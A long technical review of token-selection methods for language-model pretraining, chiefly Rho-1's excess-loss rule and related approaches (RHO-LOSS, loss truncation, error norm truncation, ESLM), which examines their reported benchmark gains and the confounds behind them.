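Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested RHO-LOSS in language-model pretraining in *No Train No Gain*. They had found that many claims of faster training relied on unfair comparisons. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, to almost zero by the end of a run, and a model tends to perform best only after this reduction. So a model trained uniformly and measured 12 hours into a planned 24-hour run will look worse than one from a run planned to last 12 hours.

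To avoid this, Kaddour and colleagues gave each method a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours and scheduled the learning rate to finish decreasing when the budget ran out. They converted running times to the equivalent on a single standard graphics processor, so that differences in hardware wouldn't affect the results. The model had 120 million parameters and resembled BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

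RHO-LOSS selected whole sequences of 128 tokens, choosing half of a pool of 3,072 for each training step. The budget included the time spent scoring the pool. Because developers can reuse a reference model for many runs, the budget excluded the time spent training it and calculating its losses, which favored RHO-LOSS.

The researchers then tested the models on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks:

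| Time budget | GLUE, uniform training | GLUE, RHO-LOSS | SuperGLUE, uniform training | SuperGLUE, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.7 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.5 | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 |

RHO-LOSS scored lower on GLUE at every budget and made no clear difference on SuperGLUE. It also did not improve validation loss on any of three text collections: web pages, Wikipedia combined with books, and a varied mix that included code and mathematics.

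The time spent scoring examples might have cancelled out a real benefit from better data, so Kaddour and colleagues repeated the 12-hour experiment without counting it. Both methods took the same number of training steps, and RHO-LOSS chose each batch from a pool ten times its size. The RHO-LOSS run took about 5.3 times as long as uniform training. It reached a slightly lower validation loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8). The GLUE gap is larger than the variation they report for either method, 0.2 points for uniform training and 0.4 for RHO-LOSS. Selection didn't improve results on the GLUE tasks even when scoring time was ignored, which is a more serious problem for the second premise than slow scoring would be.

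*A Negative Result on Gradient Matching* (2023) reports a similar failure for selective backprop, a method that favors examples with high current loss. On various image and text datasets, it didn't beat a baseline that trained on a random part of each batch. The method uses no reference model, so the result isn't direct evidence about excess loss. But it shows why researchers should compare a selection rule with random selection of the same amount of data.

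Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that much longer training runs might give different results. They also scored whole sequences, which is a limitation because a sequence can contain both a proof step and a timestamp, and an average over all its predictions may hide a large gap on one of them. Their reference model also learned from a random sample of the same text as the model in training. Lin and colleagues changed both the unit of scoring and the reference data in Rho-1, so the experiments don't refute their method. But the results make it harder to credit any gains from Rho-1 to the subtraction alone, and they are a reason to look closely at the reference model's training data.

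### What changes with a curated reference

Lin and colleagues describe excess loss as mathematically identical to the RHO-LOSS score, but they trained their reference model on text chosen for its quality and subject. The derivation still applies with this curated text in place of the held-out data, so the score estimates how much training on a token would reduce the model's loss on the curated text. Mindermann and colleagues had suggested a similar use, with a reference model trained on unbiased data guiding a model trained on biased data.

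If the reference model is trained on a random held-out sample, both models learn the same distribution. As the model in training catches up with the reference model, the average gap between their losses shrinks to zero, and any further improvement makes it negative. If the reference model is trained on curated text, the two models learn different distributions, so gaps can remain even when the model in training has nothing left to learn about its own data.

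Suppose that in a certain context a token has probability D(x) in ordinary web text and C(x) in the curated text. If each model has learned its own distribution perfectly, then

excess loss(x) = ln(1/D(x)) − ln(1/C(x)) = ln(C(x)/D(x))

Excess loss is the Moore-Lewis score for a single token, with the sign reversed. For example, if "therefore" follows a certain phrase 10 percent of the time on the web and 40 percent of the time in the curated text, and each model has learned the frequency in its own training text exactly, the word's excess loss is 1.39 nats. It is high only because the word follows that phrase more often in the curated text.

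A token can have a high excess loss because the model lacks some knowledge or because the curated text is written in a different style from the model's training data. If the curated solutions always explain a calculation in a particular way, tokens typical of that style will score highly, as will tokens that require mathematical skill. The developer may want this, particularly if the test rewards the same style. But the score depends on the choice of curated text, so it can't identify tokens that matter for every purpose.

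In the main Rho-1 experiments, the reference model and the model in training both started from the same base model. Before the first update, a token's excess loss is therefore how much training on curated text reduced the base model's loss on that token. *Train on Validation (ToV)* describes a closely related way of choosing examples for fine-tuning. The method compares a model's predictions on the available examples before and after fine-tuning on a small target set, and selects the examples whose predictions changed most. Training on these examples tended to reduce test loss on the target distribution the most. This result supports using such comparisons to match data to a known target.

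Lin and colleagues also tried a reference model trained on ordinary mathematical web pages and reported much smaller gains. But in those runs they scored tokens by the reference model's loss or entropy instead of excess loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curating the reference model's training data.

### What a context teaches after selection

Like selection by current loss, selection by excess loss can distort what a context teaches. How it does so depends on the reference model.

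Let p(w) be the true probability of token w in a certain context, q(w) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(w) the probability that the reference model gives it. The excess loss on w is ln(r(w)/q(w)). If c is the cut-off in the current batch, the model trains on w only when this score is at least c. Let k(w) be 1 for tokens that pass and 0 for those that don't. The context then teaches this distribution:

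taught probability of w = p(w) · k(w) / Σ p(v) · k(v)

The sum is over all tokens v that might come next. If the two models assign the same probabilities after a context, every possible next token has an excess loss of zero, however likely it is. Selection then keeps all of these tokens or none of them, so if the model learns anything from that context, it learns the true distribution. This is an important advantage over selecting by the current loss alone.

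Selecting tokens by excess loss distorts what the model learns when its predictions differ from the reference model's. For example, three possible next tokens A, B and C might have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The reference model has learned these correctly, but the model in training gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their excess losses are then 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. With a cut-off of zero, only A is selected, so for now the model is trained as if A always came next in this context.

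Further training corrects this particular error. Training on A raises the model's probability for A and lowers its probabilities for the other tokens. Once the model gives A more than 0.7, the excess loss on A becomes negative and the rule masks A. By then, the model's probability for B or C has fallen below the reference model's, so the rule selects that token instead. In this simplified case, the model's probabilities move towards the reference model's and stay close to them.

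The same mechanism does harm when the reference model is wrong. Suppose the model in training already has the true probabilities, but the reference model assigns 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001 to A, B and C because C hardly ever appeared in the curated text. A and B pass, and C fails with an excess loss of −4.6. Training on only A and B pushes the model toward probabilities of 0.78, 0.22 and 0. C's probability falls to about 0.001, the reference model's incorrect value, where C starts to pass again.

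A real model won't follow this path exactly. Its parameters affect many contexts at once, and Rho-1's cut-off varies because the rule keeps a fixed share of the tokens in each batch. A cut-off slightly below zero would let the model's predictions differ somewhat from the reference model's before masking began. But the calculation may explain why Lin and colleagues saw loss rise on unselected tokens.

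### Five tokens under the rule

An invented batch of five tokens shows how these effects combine. The reference model was trained on curated mathematics, and the select ratio is 60 percent, so the rule keeps three tokens.

| Token | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra step | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Timestamp | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Common word | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Yes |
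| Rare fact the reference never saw | 7.0 | 7.2 | −0.2 | No |
| Forum idiom | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | No |

Ranking by excess loss puts the algebra step first by a wide margin. Ranking by current loss would have put it third, behind the fact and the timestamp, and ranking by low reference loss would have put it second, behind a word that the model in training already predicts well. Excess loss works best on tokens like this one, which the reference model predicts well and the model in training doesn't.

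The model can learn little from the other two selected tokens, the timestamp and the common word. The rule selects them only because it has to keep three tokens and the remaining two score even lower. The timestamp also has a large effect on training, since it contributes 6.0 of the 8.6 nats of loss on the kept tokens. A select ratio of 20 percent would have kept only the algebra step, but in a batch with more useful tokens, a ratio that low would discard some of them.

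Whether dropping the idiom is a mistake depends on the developer's aim. The model in training predicts it better than the reference model does, and training on it further would probably do little for mathematics. But a developer who wants the model to keep its knowledge of informal English has a reason to include it. A reference model trained on forum posts might have a loss of 0.5 on the idiom, which would give the idiom an excess loss of 1.0 and rank it second.

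A more basic limitation is that excess loss can't distinguish a token that nobody could predict from one that neither model has learned yet. The timestamp and the rare fact are both hard for both models, but only the fact is worth memorising. Its score is only 0.4 nats below the timestamp's, and a gap that small could easily come from chance differences between the two models.

The second premise therefore holds in only one direction. A large excess loss, especially if it recurs across similar contexts, is good evidence that a model can learn to predict the token and that the token suits the reference text, but a small or negative excess loss is weak evidence that the token is useless. If the reference model had seen the fact in training and had a loss of 1.0 on it, the excess loss would be 6.0 and the fact would rank first. But the developer would then already have had a text containing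 the fact and could have trained the model on that text directly.

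## The Rho-1 experiments

Lin and colleagues assembled half a billion tokens of curated mathematics and trained the reference model on them. They then trained the Rho-1 models on ordinary web pages, so the curated text affected these models only through the reference model's losses. The Rho-1 models did far better on mathematics tests than models trained on the same pages in the usual way.

The third premise is that the Rho-1 models did better because of the selection. The experiments support this in a narrow sense, because each pair of runs, as the paper describes them, differed only in which tokens counted toward the loss. But selection might have helped either by removing useless tokens or by passing on what the reference model had learned from the curated text. The main results fit both explanations, which lead to different advice for a developer.

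### The training procedure

The procedure begins with a copy of the model that the developer wants to improve. In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues produced the reference model by giving this copy three passes of uniform training on the curated text. The developer then runs the reference model on the web pages and records its loss on every token.

The program next trains the original model on the web pages. For each batch, it computes the model's current loss on every token, subtracts the reference loss and ranks the tokens by the difference. It keeps the top 60 percent for TinyLlama and the top 70 percent for Mistral, and updates the model to reduce this quantity:

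SLM loss = −(1 / (N · k)) · Σ I(xᵢ) · ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens and k is the select ratio. I(xᵢ) is 1 if token xᵢ is among the top k by excess loss and 0 if it isn't. The reference loss therefore affects which tokens are included in the average, but all included tokens have the same weight.

Because the ranking covers a whole batch, the share of tokens kept can vary from page to page. The program might keep nearly all the tokens in a well-written proof and almost none in a list of seminar dates. The ranking also changes as the model learns, so the program may mask a token the first time it comes up and select it on a later pass through the data.

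Lin and colleagues named Rho-1 after the Greek letter ρ, which stands for the information density of the selected tokens. The name RHO-LOSS has a different origin, although the two methods use the same score.

"Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need" also states that selection adds no computation during pretraining. Ranking the tokens adds almost none, but the reference model still has to process the whole collection. If it is as large as the model being trained, this takes about a third as much computation as the training. Masking saves little computation, because the model being trained must still process the masked tokens as context.

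### Results on the mathematics tests

Lin and colleagues trained each model on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, once uniformly and once with selection. They then gave the models nine tests using few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked solutions before the new problem. Six of the tests show the range of results, in percent correct:

| Test | TinyLlama, before | Uniform | Selective | Mistral, before | Uniform | Selective |
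|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 2.9 | 6.4 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| MAWPS (short word problems) | 20.4 | 47.7 | 79.8 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 93.9 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 12.5 | 17.9 | 25.8 | 52.9 | 45.1 | 49.9 |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | 16.1 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
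| SAT (multiple choice) | 21.9 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 59.4 | 65.6 | 84.4 |
| Average of all nine | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

Selection beat uniform training on all nine tests at both model sizes. The average gain was 16.5 points for TinyLlama and 10.4 for Mistral. The paper reports no repeat runs, but these differences are too large and consistent to be chance variation between runs.

The gains varied a lot from test to test. TinyLlama gained between 23 and 32 points on GSM8K and three collections of simpler word problems, but only 1.7 points on MMLU-STEM, where its score stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Selection helped the smaller model most with problems that call for a short written calculation, and the curated text contained a great deal of similar material. The SAT test has only 32 questions, so TinyLlama's gain there represents one more correct answer,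 and Mistral's gain of 18.8 points represents six more.

Lin and colleagues also report that selective training reached the uniform model's accuracy with five to ten times less training. For TinyLlama, this required only a small gain. Uniform training raised the model's average score on GSM8K and MATH from 3.1 percent to only 4.4, so selective training had to add little more than a point to match it. The 17.5-point gap on the same tests at the end of the run is better evidence for the method.

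Further training on the same pages raised TinyLlama's nine-test average slightly, to 40.9 after 30 billion selected tokens. At a select ratio of 60 percent, the model must have processed about 50 billion tokens by then, or more than three passes through OpenWebMath. The paper has no uniform run of that length for comparison.

### What was in the curated text

The reference model's mathematical text combined problems written by GPT models with hand-curated data. *ssToken* (2025), a later paper on token selection, describes this kind of reference data as "task-related", and at least one part of the mathematical text was very closely related to the tests.

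That ingredient came from *MetaMath* (2023), which expands a set of training problems by having a language model rephrase them and by rewriting them to require forward or backward reasoning. Its developers tested the resulting models on GSM8K and MATH, which suggests they started from the training problems of those two benchmarks. Lin and colleagues don't give the proportions of their blend, so it isn't clear how much of the half billion tokens came from MetaMath.

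Training on a benchmark's training problems isn't cheating, because they are provided for that purpose. Training on its test problems is more serious. Some of MATH's original test problems had ended up in public training sets, so Lin and colleagues used a subset of the test that avoids them. The difficulty is the comparison with the two uniform baselines, which trained on OpenWebMath alone and got nothing from the curated text, directly or indirectly.

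Such text can have a large effect by itself. *MetaMath* reports that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model scored 66.5 percent on GSM8K and 19.8 on MATH after training on the paper's problems. Lin and colleagues give LLaMA-2 scores of 14.0 and 3.6 without that training. Rho-1's larger model scored 66.9 on GSM8K. The three models differ in their starting points and in how researchers tested them, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that a gain of this size on GSM8K doesn't require token selection.

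A fairer baseline would have been trained uniformly on both OpenWebMath and the curated text. An even simpler check would have been to report the reference model's test scores, which Lin and colleagues don't do. The reference model is the base model after training on only the curated text, so its scores would show how much a model learns from that text directly. If TinyLlama's reference model averaged 40 percent on the nine tests, selective pretraining would add work without producing a better model than the reference model. An average of 25 percent would mean that the Rho-1 model must have learned a good deal from the selected web tokens that the reference model had not learned from the curated text.

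### Selection as a form of teaching

Chen told Microsoft Research that one could think of the method as an attempt to "distill from the reference model to the existing model". In distillation, one model learns by imitating another. The comparison agrees with the calculation for tokens A, B and C, in which selection by excess loss pulled the model's probabilities towards those of the reference model.

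The mask conveys what a reference model has learned through a yes or no for each token. At a select ratio of 60 percent, each decision can carry at most 0.97 bits of information. Over 15 billion tokens, that comes to about 1.8 gigabytes, nearly as much as half a billion tokens of English text, which take up around 2 gigabytes. The true figure must be much lower, because neighbouring decisions are related and the current model's own losses partly determine them. Even so, the mask has enough capacity to teach the model a style of solving problems.

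Lin and colleagues present one experiment as evidence that the selected tokens are the useful ones. Over 4 billion tokens of training, they tracked the model's loss on MetaMath, a stand-in for the downstream tasks they cared about. Selective training reduced this loss substantially more than uniform training did. However, MetaMath was also part of the reference model's training data. The experiment therefore confirms that selection moves a model towards the curated text, as the theory predicts, but it isn't independent evidence that the selected tokens are good for mathematics in general.

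### After fine-tuning

Giving both models the same task-specific training afterward could help distinguish the two explanations. If selective pretraining mainly taught the model to write out solutions in the expected style, the other model should catch up quickly. If it taught knowledge that takes billions of tokens to acquire, more of the gap should remain.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 69,000 worked solutions, which taught them to solve problems by writing and running short programs. The data included solutions to training problems from GSM8K and MATH. On MATH, the smaller Rho-1 model then scored 40.6 percent and the larger one 51.8. Lin and colleagues emphasise these figures in their abstract, but the uniformly pretrained models reached 38.4 and 48.4 after the same fine-tuning. Most of the smaller model's score, a record for its size, therefore came from the fine-tuning.

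On the six tests that appear in both sets of results, TinyLlama's average gain from selection fell from 21.2 points before fine-tuning to 6.4 after it, and Mistral's fell from 10.4 to 2.8. This drop of about 70 percent suggests that much of the advantage came from something models can also learn from a small amount of fine-tuning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning tends to reduce differences between models whatever their cause, and the fine-tuned models also had programs to do their arithmetic.

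The remaining gain counts in the method's favour. The selectively trained models stayed ahead of the uniform models on all seven tests at both sizes, including five whose training problems weren't in the fine-tuning data. On those five, the average gain was 6.6 points for TinyLlama and 2.4 for Mistral. But the uniform models still had no access to the curated text, so this result doesn't show that the gain came from removing noise.

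### Selection without curated text

Lin and colleagues also tried selecting tokens without any curated text. They trained a TinyLlama model uniformly on OpenWebMath, then used it as the reference model to select tokens from the same collection. They argued that any benefit here would come from filtering out noise, since the reference model contained no information about a better distribution.

They scored tokens by the reference model's loss or by the entropy of its predictions, and kept the tokens with the lowest values. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests depended on the share kept:

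| Share of tokens kept | Selected by reference loss | Selected by reference entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (uniform training) | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 90% | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| 80% | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| 70% | 23.9 | 23.0 |
| 60% | 23.0 | 23.4 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 19.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from dropping the hardest tenth of the tokens. Dropping another 30 percent changed little, and dropping half made the model worse than uniform training. One would expect this if a small share of OpenWebMath is gibberish and most of the rest is useful or harmless.

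The best of the 21 variants scored 24.8. It kept only the tokens in the lowest 70 percent by both measures, which left 60 percent of all tokens. The best score from many runs is usually partly due to luck. The 21 variants averaged 23.1, a gain of 1.6 points, and 19 of them beat uniform training. That consistency is encouraging, but all the variants were compared with the same baseline run, so if that run turned out badly, every variant would look better than it should. Magnusson and colleagues found that repeat runs of models this size can differ by about as much as the average gain here.

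Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they used the same reference model to select tokens from a larger collection, Proof-Pile-2, which contains 55 billion tokens and includes OpenWebMath. Average accuracy rose from 24.7 to 26.5 percent, although only about 70 percent of the tokens counted toward the loss.

These gains are much smaller than the gains with curated text. On the same six tests, the main TinyLlama run improved from 21.5 to 44.1 percent, a gain of 22.6 points, while the best run without curated text gained 3.3. Both runs started from TinyLlama, trained on OpenWebMath and kept 60 percent of the tokens. This suggests that removing noise accounts for perhaps a seventh of the gain and the curated text for the rest.

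The results suggest that inference but do not establish it, because only the main run used excess loss, so the scoring rule changed along with the reference data. The paper does not report a run that combined excess loss with the OpenWebMath reference model, which would separate the two effects. Such a run might well have shown little benefit, since the model being trained and the reference model would soon have had similar losses.

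The quality of the reference model also matters when other researchers compare their methods with Rho-1. Bal and colleagues, for example, called a high-quality reference model Rho-1's main bottleneck and used ordinary pretrained GPT-2 models instead.

### How many tokens to keep

Lin and colleagues describe the select ratio as a heuristic choice. They trained TinyLlama on 5 billion tokens at ratios from 40 to 100 percent, selecting tokens by excess loss with the curated reference model, and tested it on GSM8K and MATH. Ratios of about 60 percent worked best. This shows that keeping too few tokens can hurt performance, but the best ratio probably depends on the web text, the reference data and the model. A lower ratio should work better for noisier text.

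In sample pages, most of the selected tokens were closely related to mathematics. The selection changed during training. Tokens selected at late checkpoints had relatively low perplexity early in training and relatively high perplexity towards the end. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model first learned the tokens with the most room for improvement. But some of this pattern follows from the selection rule itself. A token scores highly when its current loss is high, so tokens selected at a late checkpoint tend to be those whose loss happened to be high at that time.

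The paper also does not compare its method with keeping a random 60 percent of the tokens. Random masking is very unlikely to explain a gain of 16 points, but it could more plausibly explain the gains of one or two points without curated text.

### A small reference model and a larger student

Developers could save computation by using a small reference model to guide the training of a larger one, as Mindermann and colleagues did with images. Lin and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, with a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model as the reference.

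The nine-test average rose from 43.5 to 44.4. Scores rose by 5.2 points on SVAMP, a test of simple word problems, and by 2.4 on MATH, but fell by 3.4 on MMLU-STEM. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a small reference model can benefit a larger one. The average gain of 0.9 points is less than a tenth of the 10.4 points Mistral gained with a reference model of its own size, and it could be chance because it comes from a single pair of runs.

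The weak result makes sense if selection works partly by distillation, because a model has little to gain from imitating one that is worse at mathematics. The score could also explain it. The larger model probably predicts most tokens better than the small one does, which makes their excess loss negative. The highest-ranked tokens are then those on which the small model is least far behind, which aren't necessarily the ones the larger model should learn next. However, Llama-2 and Mistral are different models, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the reference model's size.

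### The general-purpose run

To test whether selection helps beyond mathematics, Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics in the ratio 6:3:1. They trained a new reference model on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, such as Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5.

Selective training raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points compared with uniform training on the same mix. TinyLlama had already trained on most of this text during its original pretraining, so uniform training gave it relatively little new data. The GSM8K score improved by 28.2 points, and without that benchmark the average gain would have been about 5.3 points. Scores on tests of everyday common sense hardly changed, with gains of 0.9 points on PIQA, 1.4 on HellaSwag and 0.2 on WinoGrande.

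The run shows that the method can help outside mathematics, including with code and some factual questions. But the run has the same weakness as the mathematics experiments. The uniform model didn't train on the 1.9 billion tokens of instruction data, which may well resemble some of the benchmarks more closely than web pages do.

### The comparison with DeepSeekMath

The paper's best-known claim is that Rho-1 matched DeepSeekMath, a strong open mathematics model of the time, "with only 3% of the pretraining tokens". DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of mathematical text, and the larger Rho-1 model trained on 15 billion.

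The 3 percent is the ratio of these two numbers, so it includes every token that the Rho-1 model processed. The paper's results table lists 10.5 billion training tokens for Rho-1, which includes only the selected ones and would make the ratio 2.1 percent. Neither figure includes the reference model's training, which adds three passes through half a billion tokens, a small amount next to 500 billion but data that may have mattered most.

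More importantly, the 3 percent figure leaves out what the base model had already learned. Mistral averaged 52.0 percent on the nine tests before the experiment. Uniform training on OpenWebMath raised that to 55.8, and selective training raised it to 66.2, close to DeepSeekMath's 68.4. The 3 percent figure therefore describes only the extra mathematical training that brought an already capable model close to DeepSeekMath. It doesn't mean that selection makes each token worth 33 ordinary ones. To estimate how many ordinary tokens a selected token is worth, a developer would have to measure how much uniform training the same base model needs to match selective training.

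"Matching" is also slightly generous. The Rho-1 model was ahead on GSM8K, by 66.9 to 64.1, but behind on MATH, by 31.0 to 34.2.

### Whether the other tokens do harm

Lin and colleagues base their claim that unselected tokens may damage performance on five checkpoints, taken after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 billion tokens of training. They plotted average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH against the loss on selected tokens and against the loss on unselected tokens. Accuracy was higher when the loss on selected tokens was lower, and also when the loss on unselected tokens was higher.

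They fitted this formula to both relationships:

accuracy = ln(a · L + c)

L is the average loss on one group of tokens, and a and c are constants. The paper gives a as positive for selected tokens and negative for unselected ones. If a is positive, accuracy rises as the loss rises, so the model would do better at mathematics by getting worse at the selected tokens. This contradicts the conclusion and the accompanying text, so the two signs were most likely swapped by mistake.

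Even with the signs corrected, the fit is weak evidence about harm. During selective training, accuracy and the loss on masked tokens rise, while the loss on the tokens used for training falls. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same run will be correlated. For example, the processors' cumulative electricity use would also predict accuracy very well.

The main experiment is better evidence because it changed the training. Uniform training also used the other 40 percent of the tokens and produced a worse model, so in that sense those tokens harmed training. But if selection works by pulling the model towards the curated text, the other tokens pull it back towards ordinary web pages. They could therefore lower its scores on mathematics problems without being noise, and a developer who wanted a model of the web as it is would need them.

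### Side effects and untested conditions

Lin and colleagues report that the model converged quickly on the domain of the reference text while its loss on unselected tokens rose significantly. In their plots, the average loss was around 3.5 to 3.7 nats on unselected tokens and less than 1 on selected tokens. Many unselected tokens are probably unpredictable, and a higher loss on those means little. But the average also includes tokens that an ordinary model predicts well and the reference model, after its training on mathematics, does not.

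Lin and colleagues noticed no harm from this, but their tests were poorly suited to finding any, because all nine used on the mathematics models cover mathematics or science. A model could have lost some of its French or its knowledge of history without those scores changing. Lin and colleagues propose adding a general pretraining loss, giving tokens different weights instead of dropping them, and using several reference models to avoid relying too much on one.

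Budget constraints limited the experiments to models of at most 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion training tokens. All the main results come from continual pretraining, so they don't show whether selection would help a model trained from scratch.

Lin and colleagues provide the finished models and test scripts on the project's GitHub page, which lists no training code, reference models or curated data. Other researchers can check the published scores fairly easily, but they would have to assemble similar curated data themselves before running the missing comparisons.

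## Other token-selection rules and tests by other groups

Most other groups that have tried token selection did not use curated text like Rho-1's. Several use only the losses or probabilities of the model in training, so they test more directly whether selection itself improves a model. Some groups mask the tokens with the highest loss, treating them as noise, while others mask those with the lowest loss because the model has already learned them.

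The invented batch of five tokens has an average loss of 3.4. If a developer drops one token, the first rule removes the rare fact, which had a loss of 7.0, and the average falls to 2.5. The second rule removes the common word, which had a loss of 0.1, and the average rises to 4.3.

### Dropping the highest losses

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, dropped whole training examples. Their main task was writing headlines for news articles. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the article text, such as the day Microsoft released some software. A model that learns to predict "Thursday" in that headline will invent days in others. The headlines with missing facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest. They made up over 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40, so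 a very high loss usually marked a bad example in this dataset.

Ordinary training is sensitive to such examples because loss has no upper limit. A model that gives a probability near zero to even a few of them has a very high average loss, so it learns to reserve some probability for invented facts. Kang and Hashimoto preferred a measure called total variation distance, which depends on how well an ideal judge could tell the model's text from human text. It can't exceed 1, so a few bad examples have little influence on it. It is hard to optimise directly, but they proved a limit on it for a model trained after a fraction c of the data has been dropped:

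(total variation distance)² ≤ ½ · KL divergence + 2c + c²

The divergence here measures how far the model is from the remaining data. The inequality holds whichever examples the developer drops, and dropping those with the highest loss is a heuristic for making the first term small. In the main experiment c was 0.6, so the last two terms add up to 1.56, which exceeds the maximum possible value of the left side. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at that setting, though it still motivates the method.

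The training program first uses all the data, because losses are not very informative at the start and the model can still learn grammar from a headline with an invented fact. It then skips every example whose loss is above a cut-off, which it estimates from the most recent 10,000 examples. Kang and Hashimoto scored the results with HUSE, which combines human ratings with a statistical measure of variety. The overall score rose from 0.55 to 0.58, with quality rising from 0.58 to 0.70 and diversity falling from 0.98 to 0.88. Both changes are to be expected, because the rule removes unlikely continuations whether or not they are mistakes.

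Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, tried to separate the mistakes from the rest. They point out that a token can have a high loss because many continuations are plausible, because the model hasn't learned enough yet, or because the text is wrong. Only in the last case do they want to mask it. Their score measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction of the token x that actually occurred:

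error norm = √( (1 − q(x))² + Σ q(w)² )

The sum is over all tokens w other than x. Suppose the model gives x a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6 nats. If it spreads the remaining probability evenly over 99 other tokens, the error norm is 0.99. If it puts all of it on one other token, the error norm is 1.40, close to the maximum of 1.41. With a cut-off between these two values, the rule masks the token only when the model confidently predicted a different one. Early in training the model makes no confident predictions, so all error norms are close to 1 and the rule masks nothing. When Li and colleagues trained a large GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, this phase lasted about 500 steps.

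The researchers compared the two scores, error norm and loss, on machine translation by removing whole sentence pairs. With 60 percent of the pairs removed, selecting by error norm scored 0.88 BLEU points higher than selecting by loss and 2.43 higher than selecting at random. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. But removing 10 or 20 percent by error norm only matched training on everything. The method gained more than 2 points over ordinary training when the researchers added untranslated or scrambled sentences, up to half the size of the clean data. Error norm is better than loss at finding errors, but using it helps much only if the data contains many of them.

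The error norm also can't show whether the text or the model is wrong. For example, when the model confidently predicts the wrong capital city, the rule masks the token that would have corrected it.

### Keeping the highest losses

Bal and colleagues took the opposite approach with ESLM, which trains on the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. The method has two stages and needs no reference model.

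In the first stage, the program runs a batch of 1,024-token sequences through only the first layer or few layers of the model. It makes a rough prediction at that depth (an "early exit") and computes a score for every token. It then averages the scores within each sequence and drops the sequences with the lowest averages. This stage needs little compute, since one layer out of 12 was enough for the smallest model.

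In the second stage, the program runs the remaining sequences through the whole model, scores every token again and masks the lowest-scoring ones. One version scores a token by its loss, and the other by the entropy of the model's prediction. A setting called α, for which Bal and colleagues used values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, determines the share dropped at each stage. At 0.1, the model trains on 90 percent of the tokens in 90 percent of the sequences, or 81 percent of the batch. The 19 percent dropped is much less than in Rho-1, which masked 30 or 40 percent of tokens.

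The cut-off is a "value at risk", the finance term for the loss that a portfolio will exceed only in a given share of cases. Here it is the score that a share 1 − α of the tokens exceed. If the score is the loss, training minimises the average loss of the tokens above the cut-off, known as the conditional value at risk.

That average has a worst-case interpretation. If an opponent could delete a tenth of the tokens in every batch and wanted to make the model's average loss as high as possible, they would delete the tokens with the lowest losses. This would leave exactly the tokens that ESLM's loss version keeps. The model therefore trains on the hardest mix of tokens the opponent can produce, which might help it with unfamiliar text. Bal and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a guarantee. The interpretation doesn't apply to the entropy version, and it counts noisy tokens as difficult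 ones.

On clean text, ESLM reached a target loss with 16 percent less computation than uniform training. When the researchers replaced 5 percent of the tokens to be predicted with random ones, the reduction was 5.4 percent, and with 10 percent replaced, it was 5.8 percent. They conclude that the rule reduces the effect of corrupted tokens. The version that selects tokens by loss is unlikely to do so by filtering them out, because random tokens have very high losses and the rule keeps high-loss tokens.

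### How much accuracy ESLM gained

Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on SlimPajama-6B, a collection of 6 billion tokens from seven sources, including web pages, books and code. They used two mixes, one with equal shares from each source and one with shares from an earlier method, DoReMi. Within each setting, all methods had the same budget of arithmetic operations. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning:

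| Model size and mix | Uniform training | Rho-1 | ESLM, loss | ESLM, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, equal | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| 124 million, DoReMi | 39.6 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 39.6 |
| 350 million, equal | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| 350 million, DoReMi | 44.1 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| 774 million, equal | 43.8 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| 774 million, DoReMi | 43.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

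In the first row, ESLM's loss version is 0.8 points ahead of uniform training and its entropy version is 0.5 points ahead. The standard errors for the individual tests imply that each average is uncertain by about 0.6 points because the tests have a limited number of questions. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise because they answered the same questions, but these errors leave out the variation between repeat training runs. Two tests, COPA and MultiRC, account for about two thirds of the 0.8-point gap. On COPA, the loss version got two more questions right out of a hundred. MultiRC is a reading test on which all the models scored between 53 and 57 percent.

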